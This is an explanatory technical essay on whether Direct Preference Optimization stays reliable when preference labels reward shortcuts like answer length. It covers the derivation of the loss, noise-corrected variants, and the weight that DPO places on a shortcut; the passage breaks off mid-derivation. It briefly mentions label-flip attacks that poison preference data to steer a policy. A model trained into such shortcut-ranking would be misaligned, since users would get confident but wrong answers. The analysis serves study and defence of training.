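# Is a policy trained with Direct Preference Optimization reliable when its preference labels reward shortcuts?

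## What does DPO learn from, and what is a shortcut in its labels?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example is a prompt and two answers, with a label marking one answer as better. Training raises the model's probability of the answer labeled better relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

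By 2026, DPO was typically a middle stage of training. A developer starts from a base model, which can only continue text, and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. Preference training with DPO comes next. Reinforcement learning follows, often on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics or code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, and *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, both describe roughly this order. The DPO stage can be short. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a single pass of 140 updates with 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs. DPO also takes little expertise to run, since Hugging Face's free *DPO Trainer* needs only a few lines of code.

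DPO learns which answers are good only from the preference labels. If longer answers win more often in the training data, a model can fit the labels by favouring length, whether or not anyone wanted longer answers. Length is then a shortcut. Formatting, politeness and agreement with the user can become shortcuts in the same way.

### Where the labels come from

In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks one. This produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with one answer labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers often reuse public collections of these pairs instead of gathering their own. Rafailov and colleagues used one from the AI company Anthropic that contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers and a human choice between them.

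A language model can also act as the judge. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from customer service, in which the judge is told to prefer a reply that is courteous, clear and concise and directly addresses the customer's concern. A customer asks about a late order. Reply A apologises and promises that the company is working on it, while reply B tells the customer that stuff happens. The judge reasonably picks A, although neither reply gives the status of the order. The label records that A won but not why, and it could have been predicted from tone alone.

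Some labels can be assigned without reading the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 3, an open family of language models, built 125,000 of their preference pairs by having a large model write every chosen answer and a much smaller one write every rejected answer. The larger model's answers are probably better on the whole, but any habit of style that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label.

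### From a label to a loss

DPO needs a rule that connects labels to quality. It takes the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

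Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Some disagreement among judges is therefore part of the model, and it should be greatest when two answers have similar rewards.

RLHF looks for a policy $\pi$ (the language model, seen as a rule that gives each answer a probability) that earns high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. For each prompt it maximises

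$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy that multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

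$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition the objective becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer, but solving the equation for the reward gives

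$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

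Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. It doesn't require a separate reward model to score answers or new answers from the policy.

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the trained policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference policy's. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Reward accuracy, which training tools routinely report, is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward.

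Suppose a support desk's answers should be accurate, and a customer asks where a late order is. There are two candidate answers, a short one with the right delivery date and a long one with three paragraphs of apology and a wrong date. A hurried labeller marks the long answer as chosen. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and the log-probabilities are as follows.

| | Reference policy | Trained policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
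|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, wrong answer (chosen) | −180 | −178 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Short, right answer (rejected) | −40 | −44 | −4 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.6, which implies a probability of σ(0.6), about 0.65, that the long answer wins. The loss is −log σ(0.6), about 0.44. Before training, when the policy and reference were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. An example log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, which documents a commercial training service, shows a loss of 0.684 after 8% of a run, so that policy had barely moved. On the support pair, the loss has fallen and the pair counts as a success in reward accuracy, even though the policy has learned to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

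The margin also depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the long answer's log-probability had dropped by 3 and the short answer's by 9, the margin would still be 0.6 and the loss the same, but the policy would be less likely to write either answer. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the margin more by lowering the rejected answer's probability than by raising the chosen answer's.

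With a smaller β, the policy has to change more to reach the same margin. A margin of 0.6 requires a log-ratio difference of 6 when β is 0.1, but only 0.6 when β is 1. However, β values from different training recipes are hard to compare. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. *Limite 1B* also uses 5, but it averages the implicit rewards over the length of the answer, which makes each of them far smaller.

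### Intended quality and shortcuts

The intended quality is what the labels were meant to record, which for the support desk is accuracy. A shortcut is another feature that predicts the label in the training data, in this case length. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes features that reflect an answer's true usefulness from "spurious" features, whose link with the labels may not hold in deployment.

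Whether a feature of an answer is a shortcut depends on what the developer wants, so it can't be determined from the answer's text alone. Courtesy is part of the intended quality under Xiao and Zhu's instructions to the judge. For a desk that cares only about correct delivery dates, courtesy would be a shortcut if it predicted the labels.

In an agreement pair, the answer with more of the shortcut is also the better answer, as when the longer reply is the accurate one. In a conflict pair, that answer is the worse one, as in the late order example above. Both terms describe only the answers, so the label can be right or wrong in either kind of pair.

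### Three faults that look alike

A shortcut can enter the data even when every label is correct. Suppose the support desk mostly handles billing disputes, and an accurate reply to a billing dispute has to be long. Length then correlates with accuracy. The theory of Moya and colleagues formally covers this case, because it assumes that people's preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. Their practical example, in which annotators favour longer answers of equal content, breaks that assumption and illustrates a different fault.

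That fault is systematic label error, meaning mistakes that follow a feature of the answers and so all push in the same direction. The labeller who rewarded three paragraphs of apology made this kind of error. Model judges make it too, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists inherited judge bias as a drawback of AI labels. Rafailov and colleagues found this problem when they used GPT-4 to evaluate summaries (it did not label their training data). With a simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and it gave DPO's summaries a 47% win rate against those of a rival method. When they also asked it which summary was more concise, the win rate was 54%, compared with 58% from human judges. Checking how often GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgments would not have revealed the bias, because agreement was 70% with the simple prompt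 and 67% with the corrected one, compared with 65% between one human and another.

Random label noise, unlike a shortcut, affects all kinds of pairs alike, because it comes from labellers who were tired or clicked the wrong button. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats noise as one of the main problems of data quality. Hugging Face offers a "robust" version of the loss, for which the user enters one probability that a label is flipped. Using the same probability for every pair suits random errors, but it does not describe a judge who errs only when the wrong answer is long.

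Imagine three sets of 1,000 support pairs. In every pair one answer is accurate and the other is not, and one is longer.

| Fault | Agreement pairs | Conflict pairs | Labels that pick the accurate answer | Labels that pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels, correlated shortcut | 800, all labelled correctly | 200, all labelled correctly | 100% | 80% |
| Systematic label error | 500, all labelled correctly | 500, of which 200 labelled wrongly | 80% | 70% |
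| Random label noise | 500, of which 100 labelled wrongly | 500, of which 100 labelled wrongly | 80% | 50% |

An auditor who measured only the error rate would find nothing wrong with the set in which length predicts the label best. The auditor would also find the same 20% error rate in the other two sets, although length predicts the label in only one of them. Real collections can contain all three faults at once.

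### What "reliable" can mean

"Reliable" can mean that the policy gives the better of two answers the higher implicit reward. "Better" has to be judged by intended quality, because reward accuracy is measured against the labels, and held-out pairs from the same source have the same faults. With the systematic errors in the table, a policy that always ranked the longer answer first would reach a reward accuracy of 70% but rank only half the pairs correctly.

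Users mostly care about whether the policy writes good answers, rather than whether it ranks them correctly. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never tests the policy on what it would write itself. A policy may therefore rank every pair in that set correctly and still write replies that resemble neither answer in any pair. The best-known symptom is that replies grow longer.

Either ability may also have to persist through a distribution shift, a change between training and deployment in how features of the answers occur together. Moya and colleagues point out that relying on a shortcut does no harm, to first order, as long as the shortcut's statistics stay the same as in training. The support desk could handle billing disputes for months without trouble, then run into problems when the company adds order tracking, where the accurate answer is one line.

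The same paper measures this exposure as the difference between a policy's accuracy on two groups of pairs, called the "spurious gap". From here on, "shortcut gap" means a policy's ranking accuracy on agreement pairs minus its accuracy on conflict pairs, both judged by intended quality. A policy that ranks 95% of agreement pairs and 25% of conflict pairs correctly has a gap of 70 percentage points. On a test set with 80% agreement pairs, it scores 81% overall, which looks respectable, but it scores 39% if deployment reverses the mix.

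A gap near zero doesn't by itself show that a policy is reliable, because a policy that ranks answers at random also has a gap near zero. The gap has to be interpreted together with the two accuracies. Measuring it also requires identifying the shortcut beforehand and knowing which answer in each pair is truly better.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on summaries of forum posts, then tested it on news articles. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference summaries in 36% of cases, compared with 26% for a policy trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The test changed the subject matter but did not separate quality from length or any other shortcut. They called the result initial evidence and listed generalisation outside the training distribution, compared with learning from an explicit reward function, among the questions that needed more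 comprehensive study.

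## Can the labels alone show which feature was intended?

The support desk could not detect a shortcut from the error rate alone, because what DPO learns from faulty labels depends on which pairs are mislabelled. It depends most on which answer the labels favour in conflict pairs, where the shortcut and the intended feature point to different answers.

This table uses the same 1,000 support pairs as before, of which 800 are agreement pairs and 200 are conflict pairs. The answers are the same in every row, and only the labels change.

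| Labels | Agreement pairs labelled for the accurate answer | Conflict pairs labelled for the accurate answer | Labels that accuracy predicts | Labels that length predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 100% | 80% |
| 20% flipped at random | 640 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 80% | 68% |
| The 200 conflict pairs flipped | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80% | 100% |

Both faulty sets contain 200 wrong labels. When the flips are random, accuracy still predicts the labels better than length does. When the flips fall on the conflict pairs, length predicts every label, and a policy that fits the labels perfectly ranks all agreement pairs correctly and all conflict pairs wrongly, a shortcut gap of 100 percentage points. That policy would still score 100% reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the same judge, while a policy that ranked every pair correctly would score 80%.

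Far fewer wrong labels are needed if they all fall on conflict pairs. In that case, 100 wrong labels (10% of the data) are enough for length to predict the labels as well as accuracy does. If the data held only 50 conflict pairs, 25 wrong labels would be enough.

A short calculation shows why the overall error rate is a poor guide. For a given pair, let $\eta$ be the probability that a correct label favours answer 1, $e$ the probability that the label is then flipped, and $q$ the probability that the recorded label favours answer 1. Then

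$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\,\big(\eta - \tfrac12\big).$$

The DPO loss for that pair is smallest at a margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives. This margin switches from the right sign to the wrong one when $e$ rises above one half. With random flips, $e$ is 0.2 for every pair, so a conflict pair still has a margin of log 4, about 1.4, in favour of the accurate answer. In the last row of the table, $e$ is 0 for agreement pairs and 1 for conflict pairs, so the margin for conflict pairs has the wrong sign even though the average error rate is 0.2. The calculation assumes a policy flexible enough to give each kind of pair its own margin. In simpler policies, such as the log-linear ones in the next section, error rates below one half can also move weight onto the shortcut.

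### What the labels leave undecided

Suppose the data contain only the 800 agreement pairs. A policy that ranks by accuracy and one that ranks by length can assign the same margin to every pair. If they do, any loss that depends only on the margins and the labels, including DPO's, is the same for both. More agreement pairs would not help. Which feature the policy learns then depends on other factors, such as the starting model and how easily it represents each feature.

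This argument considers only which answer has more of each feature. If features vary in degree and judges make more mistakes on close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the pattern of mistakes gives some evidence of which feature was intended. If judges often disagree over pairs that differ greatly in length but only slightly in accuracy, that suggests they care about accuracy. This evidence is weak, and it disappears if the judges themselves respond to length.

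Conflict pairs help only if their labels can be trusted. The labels in the last row of the table could come from a judge who wanted accuracy but got every conflict pair wrong, or from one who wanted length and made no mistakes. Both judges would produce the same 1,000 labels, so no analysis of those labels can show which judge produced them.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more extreme version of the same point. If each label can have its own reliability, a policy that follows every label and an opposite policy that reverses every label fit the data equally well. Their method chooses between the two by assuming that most labels are right and adding a penalty for each one it reverses.

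A single label gives little evidence of its own correctness. Even someone who knew a pair's true margin $d$, and thought a flip as likely as not, would have a probability of $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ of misjudging whether the label had been flipped. This probability is 35% at a margin of 0.6 and 12% at a margin of 2.

Identifying the intended feature requires either information from outside the labels, such as a trusted person's relabelling of some conflict pairs, or an assumption about how the labelling errors arose. Most research on noisy preferences assumes that the errors are random.

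### What holds under random label noise

Im and Li (2025) give the main proof that DPO can tolerate random noise in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* In their setting, each prompt belongs to one of two groups, and each group has a different one-token correct answer. The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers scaled to length one. Each group's embeddings cluster around their own mean direction, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly they cluster. Each of the $N$ training labels is flipped with the same probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the embedding. Training stops before the policy has moved far.

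The theorem concerns the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If the two groups point in sufficiently different directions and

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1 - \frac4N - \frac{8}{N^2d^2}$ that share is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The flip rate does not appear in the second expression, so noise below the threshold leaves the guarantee unchanged. More data moves the threshold closer to one half, while loosely clustered embeddings move it down. At a flip rate of exactly one half the expected error is 50%, and close to that point it changes almost linearly with the flip rate.

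Early in training, DPO moves the policy along the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels mixes the groups. This shrinks the difference to about $1-2\varepsilon$ of its original size but leaves its direction nearly unchanged, and still clear with enough pairs.

The theorem explains this pattern but doesn't guarantee it in any real training run. Its full version requires the cosine of half the angle between the two groups to be below 1/5, and the tangent of the same half-angle to be at most $\sqrt{\log N}$. Both conditions can hold only if $N$ exceeds $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion pairs. For datasets of realistic size, the evidence comes from experiments. Im and Li trained a linear model on 200 to 2,000 synthetic examples and found the predicted shape, with slower decline for tighter clusters and larger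 samples.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on statements that do or do not fit a persona. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024), an earlier analysis without noise, describes the format. The model reads a statement, is asked whether it would say such a thing, and should answer yes or no. In the 2025 experiments, they raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in five-point steps. Accuracy held up longer for a persona whose positive and negative statements had well-separated embeddings than for one whose embeddings were closer together.

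None of this includes a shortcut. The proof relies on random signs to keep the noise symmetrical, so the flips must be unrelated to the embeddings. Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when each example has its own rate, but they don't prove it. That is plausible if the rates are unrelated to the answers' features. It cannot hold in general, because the two faulty sets of 1,000 pairs have the same average rate but produce opposite rankings. The same caution applies to the estimates Im and Li cite that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference collection, are noise.

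Random noise also harms written answers more than a theory of ranking might suggest. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 pairs. Its win rate against a model trained with DPO on the original labels was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a fall from 58.7% to 42.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as random flips rose from 0 to 30%.

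### Noise-corrected losses

If the flip rate is known, the loss can be adjusted for it. Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss of a pair with the recorded label, and $L(l,w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

They call the method rDPO. Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss that the correct labels would have given.

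Suppose the better answer in a pair leads by a margin of 0.6 and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. The ordinary loss is 0.44 for a right label and 1.04 for a wrong one, so noise raises the average loss from 0.44 to 0.56. The corrected loss is 0.24 for a right label and 1.24 for a wrong one. Its average with noise is 0.44, the same as the ordinary loss without noise.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for log-linear policies, the rDPO correction needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

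An older alternative, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two losses instead of subtracting one: $(1-\varepsilon)L(w,l) + \varepsilon L(l,w)$. This discourages very large margins, but on average it does not equal the clean loss.

In experiments with randomly flipped labels, rDPO mostly does better than plain DPO, by varying amounts. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of labels flipped and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. In the language-model runs of Luo and colleagues, rDPO recovered only part of the lost performance, even when given the true flip rate. Average win rates were 45.3% for rDPO, 40.7% for DPO and 36.8% for cDPO. *CompassDPO* (2026), which used safety data, found that rDPO and cDPO both slowed the decline in performance, although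 it still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates.

### Why a uniform correction fails on systematic error

Random noise multiplies every pair's $q-\frac12$ by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$. A uniform correction undoes that shrinkage, but it cannot change the sign for only one kind of pair.

Applying rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ to the set in which all 200 conflict labels are wrong makes matters worse, even though 0.2 is the correct error rate. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the strength with which each pair pushes the policy towards its recorded label. At the start of training, this raises the strength from 0.5 to 0.83. Under random noise, the stronger pushes from right and wrong labels balance out because similar pairs carry both. Here every conflict pair pushes towards the longer answer, and there are no correctly labelled conflict pairs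 to offset them.

Estimating the flip rate from the data would not help either. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, but length predicts every label in this set, so cross-validation on those labels would detect no noise.

The formula gives the correct loss if the rates are right for each kind of pair. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ for agreement pairs leaves the loss unchanged, and setting $\varepsilon = 1$ for conflict pairs turns it into $L(l,w)$, which reverses the label. But to set those rates, a developer would already need to know which pairs were conflict pairs and how the judge had labeled them.

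Luo and colleagues tested the difference in simulations where a policy scores answers by a weighted sum of features. They measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. With randomly flipped labels, the average angle was 22 degrees for both rDPO and plain DPO, and rDPO mainly corrected the overall size of the weights. They then used features with a skewed distribution and made flips more likely as a feature unrelated to the true preference increased. With correct labels, the angle was 9 degrees. RW-DPO in the table below is their own method.

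| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 24° | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 37° | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 58° | 58° | 59° |

The uniform correction did not improve the direction. The damage from biased flipping depended on the data, and the same kind of flipping left the direction largely intact when the features followed a bell curve.

RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit and gives less weight to labels that the fitted policy strongly contradicts, sometimes reversing them. This works well against random flips. In the language-model runs, its win rate stayed between 53% and 55% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, even though at most half of the labels it flagged were wrong. But the method needs a starting policy that already ranks responses roughly correctly. Luo and colleagues give a counterexample in which flips fall exactly where the true ranking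 disagrees with some other ranking, as they do in the 200 conflict pairs. DPO moves towards the other ranking, and RW-DPO stays near it. A policy that ranks by length contradicts none of those labels, so RW-DPO would flag none of them. If the conflict labels were correct but the starting policy had learned to rank by length, RW-DPO could give less weight to the correct labels or reverse them.

Other methods make different assumptions about the errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the content of the pair, which fits a biased judge better than a single flip rate does. Luo and colleagues note that its estimates are consistent only if this model of the errors is correct. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who chooses which labels to flip to steer the policy.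 Their defence removes or downweights the pairs with the most influence on training, and its guarantees assume a limit on the number of flips. A limit of 200 would cover the example without identifying which 200 labels were wrong.

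## Why does the DPO loss put weight on a shortcut?

The last section mostly let a policy give each kind of pair its own margin. But real policies score answers through features that many pairs share, so learning from one pair changes the margin on others. Moya and colleagues analyse a simple policy of this kind, where linear algebra gives the weight that DPO puts on a shortcut.

### DPO as logistic regression

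A log-linear policy describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector $\phi(x,y)$. One number might measure accuracy and another length. The policy has one weight per feature, collected in $\theta$, and it sets

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big).$$

The reference policy has the same form with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ be the change that training makes, and let $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The normalising constants cancel, as $Z(x)$ did earlier, so the margin is $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ and the DPO loss for a pair is

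$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi\big).$$

Minimizing the DPO loss is a form of logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The inputs are the differences between two answers' features, and the outcome is which answer was preferred. The loss treats every feature alike, whether it measures quality or a shortcut.

The weights in $\tilde\theta$ cover only what DPO adds. If the fine-tuned model already tended to give long answers, that tendency is part of $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and remains even when DPO puts no weight on length.

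### The first update

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi.$$

The factor in the large brackets is the probability that the policy assigns to the rejected answer winning. Pairs that the policy already confidently ranks as labeled therefore have little influence on the gradient. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every factor is ½. The average gradient is then $-\frac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$ is the average difference between chosen and rejected answers.

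The first update changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much more of that feature the chosen answers have, on average, than the rejected ones. If the chosen answers are longer, the weight on length goes up. This update is the same whether raters rewarded length or accurate answers just happened to be long.

### Where the weights settle

Later updates can undo the first one, because the factor $1-\sigma$ shrinks for some pairs and grows for others. To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line, $\sigma(z)\approx\frac12+\frac z4$. The error is below 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, a range they call the local regime. The average gradient becomes

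$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\big],$$

and it is zero when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the second moments of the feature differences. Its diagonal entries measure how much two answers typically differ in each feature, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much the differences in two features vary together. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers flips the sign of $\Delta\phi$ but leaves $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ unchanged, so $\Sigma$ does not depend on the labels. The labels therefore affect the solution only through $\mu$.

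Take one quality feature and one shortcut, such as accuracy and length, and scale both so that their second moments are 1. With a cross moment of $\rho$, the solution is

$$\tilde\theta_q = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_q - \rho\,\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_q}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose that $\rho = 0.5$ and β = 0.1, and that chosen answers lead by 0.2 in accuracy and 0.15 in length on average. Then

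$$\tilde\theta_q = 20\times\frac{0.2-0.075}{0.75}\approx 3.33, \qquad \tilde\theta_s = 20\times\frac{0.15-0.1}{0.75}\approx 1.33.$$

The straight-line approximation is reasonable here, since the typical margin (the root mean square) is about 0.42.

With a shortcut weight of 1.33, each extra unit of length multiplies an answer's odds by about 3.8 relative to the reference policy. A β of 0.5 would reduce the accuracy weight to 0.67, the length weight to 0.27, and the multiplier to 1.3. The implicit rewards would not change, because they depend on $\beta\tilde\theta = 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the right-hand side does not contain β. So changing β does not change how much length counts relative to accuracy when the trained policy ranks answers.

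### The two channels

Moya and colleagues divide the shortcut's weight into two parts. In the two-feature case they are

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\left[\frac{\mu_s}{1-\rho^2} - \frac{\rho\,\mu_q}{1-\rho^2}\right].$$

They call the part with $\mu_s$ "mean spurious bias". It is present whenever chosen and rejected answers differ in how much of the shortcut they have on average. They call the part with $\rho\,\mu_q$ "correlation leakage" and describe it as weight meant for quality that leaks into a correlated shortcut. In the example, mean bias contributes +4.00 and leakage contributes −2.67, for a total of 1.33.

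The word "leakage" is slightly misleading because the minus sign means that this part lowers the shortcut's weight when quality and the shortcut are positively correlated. If chosen and rejected answers had the same average length, but $\rho$ were still 0.5, the weight on length would be −2.67. Chosen answers would be more accurate, and accurate answers tend to be long, so the equal average lengths would count as evidence against length, and the policy would learn to penalise it.

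The main theorem covers any number of features. If either the shortcut's mean difference or its correlation with quality is nonzero, then the settled weight on the shortcut is "generically" nonzero, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The proof describes these exceptions as cases of exact cancellation.

### When the channels cancel

Exact cancellation sounds like a coincidence, but it happens in the most natural ideal case. Suppose raters care only about quality, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy has features that capture quality fully. Write $D$ for the feature difference between the two answers before anyone labels them, and $\theta^\dagger$ for the raters' own weights, with zeros for every shortcut. A rater prefers answer 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top}D)$. The chosen-minus-rejected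 difference is $D$ if answer 1 wins and $-D$ if it loses, so

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\,\big(2\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top}D)-1\big)\Big] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[DD^\top\big]\,\theta^\dagger = \tfrac12\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger,$$

where the middle step uses the same straight-line approximation as before. Substituting this into $\Sigma\tilde\theta = \frac2\beta\mu$ gives

$$\tilde\theta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\theta^\dagger.$$

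DPO recovers the weights the raters gave each feature, including weights of zero. The shortcut's weight therefore converges to zero, even though the shortcut has a positive mean difference and correlates positively with quality.

In the two-feature example, if raters put a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and none on length, the mean difference is 0.2 for accuracy and 0.1 for length. The DPO loss then puts a weight of 4 on accuracy. Its weight on length is 0 because the mean-bias part, 2.67, and the leakage part, −2.67, cancel.

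This result holds without the approximation. When a logistic model has the right features, its average loss is smallest when it predicts the true probability for every pair, which it does at $\beta\tilde\theta = \theta^\dagger$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, no other weights minimize the loss.

The weight DPO settles on for a shortcut depends on whether chosen answers have more of the shortcut than their lead in quality predicts. It is not enough that better answers tend to have more of it. In the example, a lead of 0.2 in accuracy predicts a lead of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in length. The observed lead in length was 0.15, and the excess of 0.05 accounts for the whole weight of 1.33.

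The theorem is correct as stated, but it holds only "generically", meaning for all $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ outside a set of zero volume. In practice, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ don't vary independently, because a labelling rule connects them, and the excluded set can contain the case that developers are aiming for.

### What makes the weight nonzero

The ideal case requires a policy that can measure quality fully, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the raters still have a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and none on length, but the policy's accuracy feature is the true accuracy plus an equal amount of unrelated noise. The mean differences are still 0.2 and 0.1, but the noise doubles the accuracy feature's second moment to 2, and the weights become 1.71 for accuracy and 1.14 for length. Length gets weight because it now carries information about accuracy that the policy's noisy feature lacks.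 If the accuracy feature were pure noise, all the weight would go to length. Similarly, a support-desk model that cannot look up an order cannot distinguish a right delivery date from a wrong one, but it can easily distinguish a long reply from a short one.

Raters swayed by length are a more direct cause. If raters put a weight of 0.33 on accuracy and 0.13 on length, DPO would learn the original weights of 3.33 and 1.33. In that case, DPO copies the raters' preferences correctly, and the error is in their judgments.

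The support desk's 1,000 pairs show how little bias this takes. Score each feature difference as +1 or −1, according to which answer has more of it. The margin in favour of the accurate answer is $\beta(\tilde\theta_q+\tilde\theta_s)$ in agreement pairs and $\beta(\tilde\theta_q-\tilde\theta_s)$ in conflict pairs. If labels are wrong at a rate $a$ in agreement pairs and $c$ in conflict pairs, the loss is smallest when

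$$\beta\,\tilde\theta_s = \frac12\left[\log\frac{1-a}{a} - \log\frac{1-c}{c}\right].$$

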